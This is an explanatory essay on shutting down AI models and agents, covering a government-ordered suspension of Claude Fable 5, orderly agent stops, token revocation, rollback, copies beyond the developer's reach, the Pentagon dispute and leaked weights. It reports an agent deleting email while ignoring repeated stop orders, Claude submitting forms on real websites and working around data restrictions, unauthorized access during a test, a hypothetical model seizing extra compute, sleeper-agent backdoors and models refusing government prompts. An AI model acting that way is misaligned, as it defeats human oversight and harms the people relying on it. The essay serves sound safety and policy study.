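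This halt was relatively easy. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, and its partners cooperated. The model didn't resist. Nobody had to find copies of the weights, which Anthropic kept, and customers had been using the models for only three days. The halt is good evidence that a developer with willing partners can close the main public channels within hours. It provides very little evidence about what would happen if a developer refused, or if a model had copied itself somewhere else.

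Even the evidence about Anthropic's own machines is incomplete. The company said in its statement that it was removing access "for all users" and that the order covered its foreign employees. It did not say whether its American employees would keep using the models or whether it had unloaded the serving copies, and outsiders could not have determined this by testing.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

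The order did not require Anthropic to stop serving Americans. It barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Herrera and Nolan explained that under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreigner access to a model counts as exporting it, even if that person is sitting in an office in San Francisco. (Whether export law really stretches this far is a separate question.)

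Anthropic could already block users by country, and it prohibited access from China, but that would not have been enough here. A network address can suggest where a computer is but not its user's nationality, and the order treated a French engineer in Ohio differently from an American in Paris. Determining nationality was even harder through the API, because an API key usually belongs to a company whose program may pass on questions from thousands of people unknown to Anthropic.

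Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the same reason: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Although the order covered only some users, Anthropic cut off all of them to avoid risking the criminal and civil penalties threatened in the commerce secretary's letter. With a few weeks' notice, it might have been able to keep serving organizations that had checked their own staff.

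### Open sessions and the move to Opus 4.8

Willison tested only new requests, so his test does not show what happened to replies Fable 5 was already writing at 9:59pm. If Anthropic let them finish, a very long one could have continued until about 10:20pm. Users could switch to Opus 4.8 to continue their stored conversations, but it would not have anything Fable 5 had planned and not yet written.

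On the API, customers had to switch models themselves. Willison's script received a 404 error, which means that the server cannot find what was requested, with the message "Claude Fable 5 is not available. Please use Opus 4.8." A program that requested Fable 5 by name would keep failing until someone changed the name, unless it had already been given a list of substitutes. Opus 4.8 was a weaker model and cost half as much per token, according to tokenmixai's price list.

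Anthropic could have redirected the requests instead. Its safeguards already sent some queries to Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, Anthropic said at the launch. Sending every query there would have kept more programs running. But a customer who has tested a program with one model may not want another to take over unannounced. A silent substitution is harder to notice than an error and could produce worse work for days before anyone looked into it. tokenmixai recommended that companies record both the model they asked for and the model that answered.

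The substitute also needs enough spare capacity for the extra requests. Suppose, for illustration, that the Opus 4.8 copies were 70% busy and that Fable 5 was handling half as many requests as Opus 4.8, of similar length. If all of Fable 5's users moved over, Opus 4.8 would need 70% × 1.5 = 105% of its capacity. Replies would slow down or fail until engineers had loaded Opus 4.8 onto the chips that Fable 5 had been using. This is a reason to unload a halted model promptly, even when nobody fears it will restart.

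Something like this may have happened on June 12. IsDown (2026), another service that copies status pages, lists "elevated errors" on Opus 4.8 at 10:03pm, four minutes after the API first refused Willison's test. The entry gives no cause, and the log has four more entries for Opus 4.8 problems over the next few days, so the timing could be a coincidence.

### How access came back

The models returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The next day Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide on its own apps and platform, and said Amazon, Google and Microsoft would follow as quickly as possible.

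Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognize the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

Fable 5 returned unevenly on Bedrock. When Classmethod tested it at 2:50am Eastern on July 1, Amazon's catalog listed the model as active in five regions, up from two at launch. Requests using the model's name for American regions worked, but requests using its worldwide name failed with two different errors. In all five regions, requests through a second Bedrock interface returned a message that the model did not exist. Anyone who had checked the halt by looking at the catalog, or by testing only one of these interfaces, could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

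### Restrictions short of a halt

A developer that discovers a problem with a model doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping it for everyone. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, made the case for preparing a range of responses in advance. They wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, when GPT-4 was a few months old, and they limited it to models whose developers control access. Their five kinds of correction run roughly from mild to severe:

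- Restrictions on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved users who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- Limits on frequency. It caps the number of prompts in a given time, or the number of users or applications.
- Restrictions on capabilities. It filters dangerous outputs, shortens the text that the model can take into account, stops customers from training the model further, or tries to train a dangerous ability out of it.
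- Restrictions on uses. It bans high-stakes applications, offers only narrow versions of the model, or takes away tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown. It withdraws the model from the market, cuts the power to the machines that run it, or destroys the model and its data. It may also promise not to bring the model back without an independent review.

Developers were already using some of these measures in 2023. O'Brien and colleagues mention that OpenAI had blocked users in Italy and had taken down a tool for detecting AI-written text because it was inaccurate. More recently, the new classifier on Fable 5 restricts the model's capabilities, and Mythos 5 returned to selected American organizations through a list of approved users.

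On the morning of June 12, a milder correction such as a cruder filter might have satisfied officials, who wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. After 5:21pm, a filter would not have helped, because the order restricted who could use the models rather than what they used them for.

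Partial restrictions can also leave the problem running. In one scenario invented by O'Brien and colleagues, a model takes over requests meant for its other copies to get more computing power for designing an antiviral drug. About 15% of replies are unrelated to what users asked, rising to about 30% an hour later. An automatic rule shuts off the API for all but a few essential customers once 3% of replies are unsatisfactory, but those customers keep receiving unrelated replies. By 5am the team on duty has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The team leader then halts the model, which the written plan allows without approval from the chief executive, who is asleep.

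In this story, the rule would probably have fired late. Only about a tenth of the bad replies reach a person who could mark them as unsatisfactory, because software uses the rest. If the 3% threshold refers to all replies, complaints would reach it only when about 30% of replies were bad, even if every one of those people complained. An alarm that relies on complaints needs a low threshold, or some other way to check the replies that nobody reads. But a threshold that is too low causes false alarms, which O'Brien and colleagues worried staff would learn to ignore.

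In another of their scenarios, a company considers keeping approved customers connected while shutting out everyone else, but decides against it because attackers could break into the approved accounts. I expect real developers to face this choice often, since the customers with the strongest case for an exemption, such as hospitals and power companies, are also attractive targets.

### Why companies hesitate, and what they promise

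Stopping a model breaks customers' software, and some of those customers will switch to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as central to why a company might keep a dangerous model running. The company also stands to lose money and reputation, and it may face legal claims. In some industries, a sudden loss of service could itself lead to deaths. If only the careful companies withdraw their models, the less careful ones gain customers, so each company has a reason to wait for the others.

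They expected the reluctance to grow as more products came to depend on each model. Their examples of quick withdrawals were Tay, a chatbot that began producing offensive messages, and Galactica, a model that made up scientific facts. Microsoft withdrew Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, before many products had been built on either. Fable 5 had also been out for three days, but its developer, Anthropic, was under far more commercial pressure. Herrera and Nolan noted that Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares. They described the export controls as an existential threat to the company.

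Anthropic also thought that the government was wrong about the danger. It later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the technique from attackers. Because Anthropic disagreed about the danger, we also can't learn from the events of June 12 whether a company would halt a profitable model on its own initiative if its staff believed the danger was real.

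To make that decision easier, O'Brien and colleagues recommended settling as much as possible beforehand. They said contracts should allow the developer to restrict or halt a model, and should exempt such emergencies from guarantees of continuous service, because those guarantees might push a company to bring a dangerous model back too soon. Customers whose work affects safety should have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer's plan for a halt should cover partners that hold the weights or supply the chips, and should name the person or people who can order one. As an example of giving many people that authority, O'Brien and colleagues pointed to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

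After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations" once it had confirmed the severity. It also said it would set up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

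This promise commits Anthropic to start a mitigation quickly, but not to halt the model. The mitigation could be a new filter, a block on certain accounts or a full withdrawal, and the company set no deadline for finishing it. The promise also covers only jailbreaks, in which a person misuses the model, so it would not apply to a model that caused harm without such prompting, like the one in the antiviral scenario.

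## What happens to AI agents in the middle of a task?

Suppose a company's AI agent was using Claude Fable 5 to book a business trip at 9:59pm on June 12, 2026, when Anthropic's API began refusing requests for the model. The agent would have received an error instead of its next step. If it had already paid for the flight, the payment would have stood, but the hotel would have gone unbooked. Any program the agent had set up to check for cheaper fares would have kept running.

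### The parts of an agent

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a model plus the components that make it work, such as its memory and the software around it. For a shutdown, it helps to separate five parts.

| Part | In the travel example | After the model halts |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Chooses the next step, such as searching for hotels | Stops |
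| The software that runs the loop | Sends the record to the model, carries out the step the model chooses, and adds the result to the record | Keeps running, and may give up, try again or call another model |
| The stored state | The employee's request, the steps so far, the flight's booking number | Stays on disk |
| The credentials | Tokens for the airline's booking system and the company's card | Work until they expire or someone revokes them |
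| Programs and scheduled jobs the agent has started | An hourly fare check | Keep running |

Stopping inference stops only the model. The agent's other parts may be on an employee's laptop, in a rented cloud server or in an airline's systems, and the model's developer often has no control over any of them.

The task in the last row can continue without a model, because once an agent has written a short script that looks up a fare every hour, the script is ordinary code. A script that only reads prices is harmless, but an agent could just as easily schedule one that buys a ticket when the price drops below $300.

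### Software that carries on with another model

When the model stops answering, the simplest agent software crashes or reports the error. Other software waits and tries again. Some software switches to the next model on a list of fallbacks.

If a customer had already put Claude Opus 4.8 on its fallback list, the customer's agent could have continued the same task within seconds on June 12. The new model would have received the same record, and the software would have used the same credentials. The travel agent's owner would want a fallback to do this, but if someone halted the model to stop what its agents were doing, another model would still be doing it.

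Switching models may remove a fault in Fable 5's weights, but it won't remove anything harmful in the record, such as a malicious instruction the agent picked up from a web page. The second model might also be less capable than Fable 5 but have permissions that somebody chose for Fable 5.

Waiting has a different risk, which is that the task may be out of date by the time the agent resumes it. Fable 5 came back on July 1, so an agent that had been retrying since June 12 could have resumed more than 18 days later and paid for a hotel for a conference that was already over. Software that saves unfinished tasks should check how old they are and whether anyone still wants them before restarting them.

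### Summer Yue's inbox

Stopping the software can also be difficult. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was using OpenClaw, free agent software that people install on their own computers. She asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that the agent's record outgrew the space available, and the software replaced older material with a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting email.

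Yue was following this on her phone. A screenshot on Willison's blog (2026) shows her asking at 6:00pm what is going on, telling the agent at 6:01 not to do that, and telling it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the Mac mini. The agent stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", as she told it afterwards in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

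It is less clear how many emails Yue lost. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, puts the number in the hundreds, but an AI wrote the summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. Yue's account supports the claim that emails were deleted. At least one of the commands in her screenshot was meant to move messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

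The lost instruction explains why the deletions started, but not why the orders to stop had no effect. In many agents, the software passes chat messages to the model as ordinary text. If the software is working through a series of commands, it may not pass a message on until they are finished, and the model may not obey the message even if it reads it in time. A dependable stop control has to act on the software, so that it does not run the next command, whatever the model writes.

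OpenClaw later apologized and promised it would not happen again. That promise was also text in the agent's record, so the next compaction could remove it unless the software had saved it somewhere safer.

### An orderly stop

Killing everything on the machine was the right choice for Yue, who had one agent, one computer and no time. A company with hundreds of agents on many machines needs a procedure that also deals with what they leave behind. It might go like this:

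1. Find every running agent, along with its owner, the model it uses, its credentials, and whatever it has started.
2. Block new actions. If the agents' requests to other systems pass through a gateway, one new rule there can refuse them all.
3. Revoke the credentials, in case some requests don't go through the gateway.
4. End the child processes, which are programs the agent started, and any sub-agents to which it handed parts of the task. Cancel the scheduled jobs too.
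5. Record the state, including what each agent had done and which requests were still waiting for an answer.
6. Undo the half-finished work or complete it.

In practice these steps overlap. Engineers should block agents that are causing harm without waiting for a complete list of agents. Some of the state may exist only in a running program's memory, so they should suspend the program and copy that memory before ending the program. They also need to disable anything that restarts programs automatically. Otherwise a supervisor program that detects a missing agent may launch a new one.

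On most operating systems, ending a program doesn't necessarily end the child programs it started, and a scheduled job starts again at its next set time. Even shutting down the computer may only postpone a job. When Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork, its agent for office work, in February 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that a task missed while the computer was asleep would run automatically when the computer woke. Closing a laptop would therefore not stop such a task unless the user also cancelled it before reopening the lid.

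The second step relies on a design that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends for agents. This white paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, a nonprofit that develops standards for logging in to online services. In the design, one component intercepts each request and another decides whether to permit it, using rules that the company keeps in one place. The design lets a company block payments and deletions while still letting investigators look at the agent's accounts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *agentic identity and access control* (2026) also treats gateways as the place to enforce such rules.

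Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers, add four questions to settle before giving the order: where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism, and how anyone will check that it worked. A list of the company's own agents won't help much if an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that case to require several broad measures at once and to involve more organizations.

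### Finding the agents

The list is still hard to make for agents that haven't escaped, because each organization sees only part of the activity. The model's developer sees requests arriving under an API key, but usually not the computer the agent runs on or the accounts it can use elsewhere. The airline sees a booking and may take it for the employee's. South describes this as a common gap in today's records, with services logging an agent's actions for a user as the user's own. If the airline can't tell the agent from the employee, it can't stop the agent without locking out the employee.

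South's remedy is a token that names both the employee who gave permission and the agent using it. The airline could then refuse the agent and still serve the employee. The token would not work for agents that click and type in a web browser as a person would, because they bypass the interfaces where services check such tokens.

Chan and colleagues propose giving each agent instance an ID. An instance is one agent working for one user, with its own history, tools and memory. The ID could link to information about the agent and to a person or company responsible for it, as a license plate can be traced to a driver without displaying the driver's name. It could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Ordinary access tokens can't do this because each applies to a particular service, and network addresses can't because they change and several users can share one.

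Another proposal is to give agents their own channels to online services, separate from the ones people use. If a harmful program were spreading from agent to agent, an airline could close its agent channel and let human customers continue to book. This would not cover every agent, because one that can use the ordinary website has little reason to use the agent channel unless it is faster or more reliable. IDs have drawbacks too, since criminals could steal them and leaked records of their use would help attackers choose targets.

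An ID that only one company recognizes is of little use outside that company. Chan and colleagues contrast this with tools for reviewing or reversing an agent's actions, which are useful even if only one company installs them. An internal inventory of agents is also useful to a single company. Microsoft and Okta have developed products that let a company approve, list and audit its agents much as it does its employees, but South found that different vendors' systems worked together only to a limited extent.

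Agents that individuals run on their own machines are harder to count. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor them, and suggest that the businesses and other agents dealing with them could report incidents instead. In September 2026, Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that agents were running in networks where "nobody can see them or verify who built them". *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) reported his remark along with a bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would have NIST, the US standards agency, write standards for controlling agents.

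### Fifty more minutes

Once someone has found an agent, its credentials need to be dealt with separately, because they can keep working after the model stops. Suppose the travel agent received a one-hour token for the airline's booking system at 9:49pm on June 12, ten minutes before the API refused its next request. Unless somebody revoked it, the token would have worked until 10:49pm, fifty minutes after the model stopped. During those fifty minutes, a fallback model, a leftover script or a thief could have used it to change bookings.

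The airline would have accepted the token because many services check tokens without contacting whoever issued them. If the token's expiry time and digital signature are in order, the service lets the request through. This check is quick and works when the issuer is offline, but the service will accept an unexpired token even after the issuer has revoked it.

For a token with lifetime T that is already a minutes old, the time left is T − a. If a company has 1,000 agents with one-hour tokens, issued at times spread evenly over the past hour, the share still valid t minutes after the halt is

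1 − t/60

After 15 minutes, 750 of the tokens still work, and after half an hour, 500 do. With five-minute tokens, all of them would expire within five minutes. But the agents would together have to renew their tokens 12,000 times an hour instead of 1,000, and a short failure of the system that issues tokens would interrupt all the agents' work.

The calculation assumes that no agent can renew its token after the halt. Tasks often outlast tokens, as South notes, so agent software commonly also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. An engineer who overlooks this could wait out the fifty minutes and find the agent still connected. If somebody tells the issuer to refuse renewals, the agent can stay connected for at most fifty minutes, and cutting it off sooner requires telling the airline too.

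Standards exist for telling the airline. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how organizations can tell one another about security events, including revocations, in close to real time. OpenID Provider Commands, another of the foundation's protocols, lets the system that handles a company's logins directly order an outside service to end an account's session, using a command such as "Unauthorize". Both work only if the service has installed software to receive the message and act on it.

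Sub-agents make revocation harder. If the travel agent hands the hotel search to a second agent, the second agent should get a token with fewer permissions. The first agent can request that token from a central server, which takes time but leaves the server with a record of what to revoke. Some newer tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the first agent make the restricted version without contacting anyone. The sub-agent can then do the same for a third agent. South calls revocation in such systems "largely unsolved", because there is no clear way to pass a revocation down the whole chain immediately.

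A time limit is also a poor measure of how much an agent can do. South gives the example of an agent that manages an advertising budget and makes hundreds of changes within seconds. The white paper therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well. A token good for 20 operations allows at most 20, however late the revocation arrives. One of those could still be a very large payment, so a spending limit would also be necessary.

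Revoking a token leaves the agent registered, and the agent may be able to obtain another token. South distinguishes this from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity and all its permissions from every connected system. De-provisioning is the safer end point for a compromised agent, but investigators should first save a list of what the agent could reach. The people cleaning up also need their own credentials, because if only the agent's token could cancel the flight, revoking it makes the flight harder to cancel.

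### Undoing half a booking

Within one database, engineers can arrange for a group of changes to happen together or not at all. If the power fails halfway, the database restores the earlier values. Engineers can't normally do this across an airline, a bank and a hotel, because none of the three will freeze its records while it waits for the others. Instead, the designer of the process gives each step a compensating transaction that someone can run later to reverse it, such as releasing a held seat or refunding a charge.

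Say that the agent held a seat, charged $600 to the company's card, and stopped before the airline issued the ticket. If it has completed steps T₁ to Tₖ, the cleanup runs their opposites in reverse:

Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁

In this case the refund comes first, then the release of the seat. Reversing the order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the refund may need the booking number, which releasing the seat could cancel.

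Compensation doesn't put everything back exactly as it was. The card statement shows a charge and a refund, possibly days apart, and the airline may keep a fee. If the agent had emailed a client to announce the arrival time, the most anyone can do is send a second email correcting the first. Finishing the task is often better. If the employee still needs to travel and the seat is paid for, a person can have the airline issue the ticket. Undoing makes more sense when the task was harmful or nobody had authorized it.

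The hardest step to handle is one whose outcome is unknown. Halting the model usually avoids this problem, because the software can finish its current request and record the result before its next call to the model fails. Killing the software, as Yue did, can interrupt it after it sends a payment but before it receives a reply. The log then shows a request without a result. Sending the payment again might charge the card twice, so someone has to ask the bank whether the first one went through. Many payment systems let the sender put a unique number on each request, and they charge only once if the same number arrives twice. An agent's software should save that number before it sends the payment, because it may be killed immediately afterwards.

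Chan and colleagues use the word rollback for any mechanism that voids or undoes an agent's actions. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments and social networks take down posts, but an injury caused by a robot can't be undone. In 2024, Patil and colleagues built a research system that runs a language model's actions and can return to an earlier saved state. That works for files and databases under the system's control, but an outside company has to agree to reverse its side of a transaction. Chan and colleagues point out that merchants may not want to, since orders that might be reversed make demand harder to predict. Easy reversals could also make developers and users less careful, because someone else would bear the consequences of their mistakes. Insurance that charges users a premium or deductible could be one way to address this.

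### What has been built

In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that its focus was the gap between what people expect of agents and what developers have implemented. The table shows the state of the main tools as described in sources dating from 2025 onward.

| Tool | Use in a stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens with limited permissions | Restrict what an agent can reach, and for how long | In wide use. They work well within one company and less well across several, according to South |
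| Company inventories of agents | Show which agents exist and who owns them | Products from Microsoft, Okta and others, with limited compatibility |
| Shared Signals Framework | Tells other services about a revocation | A defined protocol. Consistent adoption is still a goal |
| A standard entry for agents in company directories | Lets one deletion remove an agent from every connected system | An experimental draft |
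| Tokens that name both user and agent | Let a service stop the agent and keep the user | Partly available in existing standards, with proposals for agents |
| Agent IDs shared between companies | Connect an agent's actions on different services, and its sub-agents | Proposed by Chan and colleagues |
| Oversight layers, which flag an action and let someone reject it | Block an action before it happens | Some agent software includes them |
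| Rollback | Undoes completed actions | Exists in banking and some other fields. General tools for agents are at the research stage |

A company that keeps its agents on its own systems could therefore carry out most of an orderly stop with existing tools. The gaps are mostly in stopping agents that work across companies, as the travel agent did.

### Cutting the connection and leaving the model on

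Anthropic found a way to stop some of its agents' actions without stopping the model. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on October 9, describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, or worked around restrictions on access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It responded to these cases by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

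Claude went on running, both in the tests and for customers. An agent in an internal test could still choose to submit a form, but the form had no way to reach a real website. Engineers did not have to find the fault in the model first, or interrupt anyone who was using it. Anthropic could do this because it controlled the machines on which the tests ran. (Cutting off a model from outside, against its operator's wishes, is a different problem.)

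The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has similarly stopped enabling internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organizations learn less about how an agent will behave online when they test it without internet access.

The cut was also limited to evaluations, but some of the actions had taken place during Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude. It could not withdraw the forms Claude had already submitted, so Anthropic had to notify the agencies about them.

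All these measures depend on somebody noticing a problem. Yue noticed within minutes because the agent was reporting each command to her phone. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a test, but nobody noticed until August, when there was no running task left to stop. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 test records had missed a set of records that included the one for this incident.

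Anthropic then searched much more widely. A first pass over about 481 million records picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute per record, one person working full time would have needed more than 70 years. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show how often such a search misses something, and a model may share blind spots with the related models it reviews.

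Searching old records can't stop an action in progress. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic built to monitor its tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to leave it, or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. A blocked action doesn't have to be undone, but the classifier can block only what it detects, and only in software that waits for its result. An agent on a home computer would need a similar check built into the software that runs it.

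## Which copies are beyond the developer's reach?

Anthropic controlled the machines that ran its tests, but many copies of AI models run on machines that belong to someone else. Sometimes the developer can only ask the owner to stop running the model.

| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it | Can the developer stop it remotely? | Could the developer verify the stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own or rented machines | The developer | Yes | Yes, from its clusters' logs |
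| A cloud partner's machines | The partner | Usually by asking the partner | Partly. It can send test requests, but needs the partner's logs for the rest |
| A customer's own hardware | The customer | Only if the software needs regular permission from the developer | Only by inspection, or if the hardware reports back |
| Phones and laptops | The user, and sometimes the maker of the device or app | Often, for a model built into an app. No, for one the user downloaded separately | Only for devices that report back |
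| A network cut off from the internet | The organization that runs it | No | Only if the organization lets someone in to check |
| Anywhere, from published weights | Whoever runs each copy | No | No. The developer doesn't know who has the file |
| Anywhere, from stolen weights | The thief, or the owner of the machine | No | No. The developer may not know about the theft |

A developer that licenses weights to a customer can write the serving software so that it runs only with a signed permission that expires after, say, 30 days. To stop the model, the developer stops issuing permissions. This can work even on a network cut off from the internet, because someone can carry each new permission in on a drive. But a copy whose permission was renewed yesterday can run for another 29 days, and the customer's engineers might remove the check. To make the check harder to remove, the developer can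 encrypt the weights and release the key only to a chip that has proved which software it is running. Nvidia's data-center chips have supported this kind of protection, called confidential computing, since the H100.

The chip's proof, called an attestation, also helps verify a shutdown, but it covers only the chip that signs it. A customer with a second, unencrypted set of weights could prove that one server had stopped and still run the model on another.

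Copies on phones are easier to reach when the model comes with the device or an app. Apple and Google put small language models on phones and can replace them through software updates. But a phone that stays offline keeps the old model, and someone who has downloaded open weights to a laptop can keep running them without the developer's updates.

A copy can also move from one row of the table to another. In January 2024 a compressed model from Mistral, a French AI company, appeared on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy carried a watermark. This hidden mark could help Mistral trace the leak, but it couldn't stop anyone from running the file.

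### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

The clearest public evidence about copies on closed networks comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, demanded terms that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On March 3, 2026, he declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the department, and contractors working for it, from using Claude in that work.

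The department argued in part that Anthropic might switch Claude off. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Michael also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, and wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

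Anthropic told the courts that it could not do what Michael feared. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, wrote in a March court filing that the company lacked the access to disable Claude or alter its behavior "before or during ongoing operations", according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that once Claude is running in one of the department's classified environments, the company cannot access it or see how the department uses it, and has no technical means to disable or change it. According to the brief, Anthropic can influence a model only before deployment, and the government tests every version before using it.

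Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. But Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene, as Judge Rita Lin explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the contract's ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

Before Lin ruled on August 27, the government had backed away from its claim about remote access. Lin wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks any such access". The government argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, citing the company's increasingly hostile manner in the press. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude and ruled the designation unlawful.

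Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second, broader law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., could review that decision. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the department would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, again stressed trust and warned that Anthropic might draw "new red lines".

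On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a national security risk. He pointed to restrictions that Anthropic builds into the model, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (The California case included an example from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude and the model refused some of its prompts.)

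Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The judges had already noted the department's reliance on Anthropic for regular updates in an April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

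The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority read "deny" as declining to grant or allow something, regardless of motive, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage, and had not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its terms. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

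The majority therefore did not find that Anthropic could turn off a copy already running on a classified network, but it accepted that Anthropic has power over the department's next copy. This power would be of little use in an emergency, because the old version would keep running if the company withheld an update. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous fault in Claude Gov, it would have to persuade the department to stop the model, and it could not check for itself that the department had done so.

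The Pentagon itself could swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, though the people who rely on the model need much longer to adjust. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude.

The government's worry about what a developer does before deployment has some technical basis, though Lin saw no sign that Anthropic had tampered with anything. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A developer could in principle hide a refusal the same way, and a tester who never tried the right prompt would miss it.

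Someone worried about dangerous AI would like Anthropic to be able to halt every copy of Claude within minutes. But then a private company, or anyone who stole its credentials, could halt Claude in the middle of a military operation. Foreign customers might also worry that the developer's government could order a halt. Customers all over the world lost access to Fable 5 in June because of an order from Washington.

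The customer could keep control of the switch under a contract that requires it to stop the model within, for example, an hour of a warning. The customer could then use logs or an inspection to prove that the model had stopped. This seems workable when the developer and the customer agree about the danger. In June, however, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was, and a military customer in the middle of an operation would have strong reasons to doubt a warning.

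### Published weights

Anthropic knows whom to contact at the Pentagon, but a company that publishes its weights generally has no list of the people who hold them. Each download is a complete working copy that never has to contact the publisher again. If 1,000 people have the file and 99% delete it on request, ten people still have it, and any of them can make a thousand more copies.

Meta could not recall its LLaMA language models after their weights leaked. It announced the models, which had up to 65 billion weights, in February 2023 and offered the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people downloading a file pass pieces of it to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people who already had the files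 kept them. Within two weeks of the announcement, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

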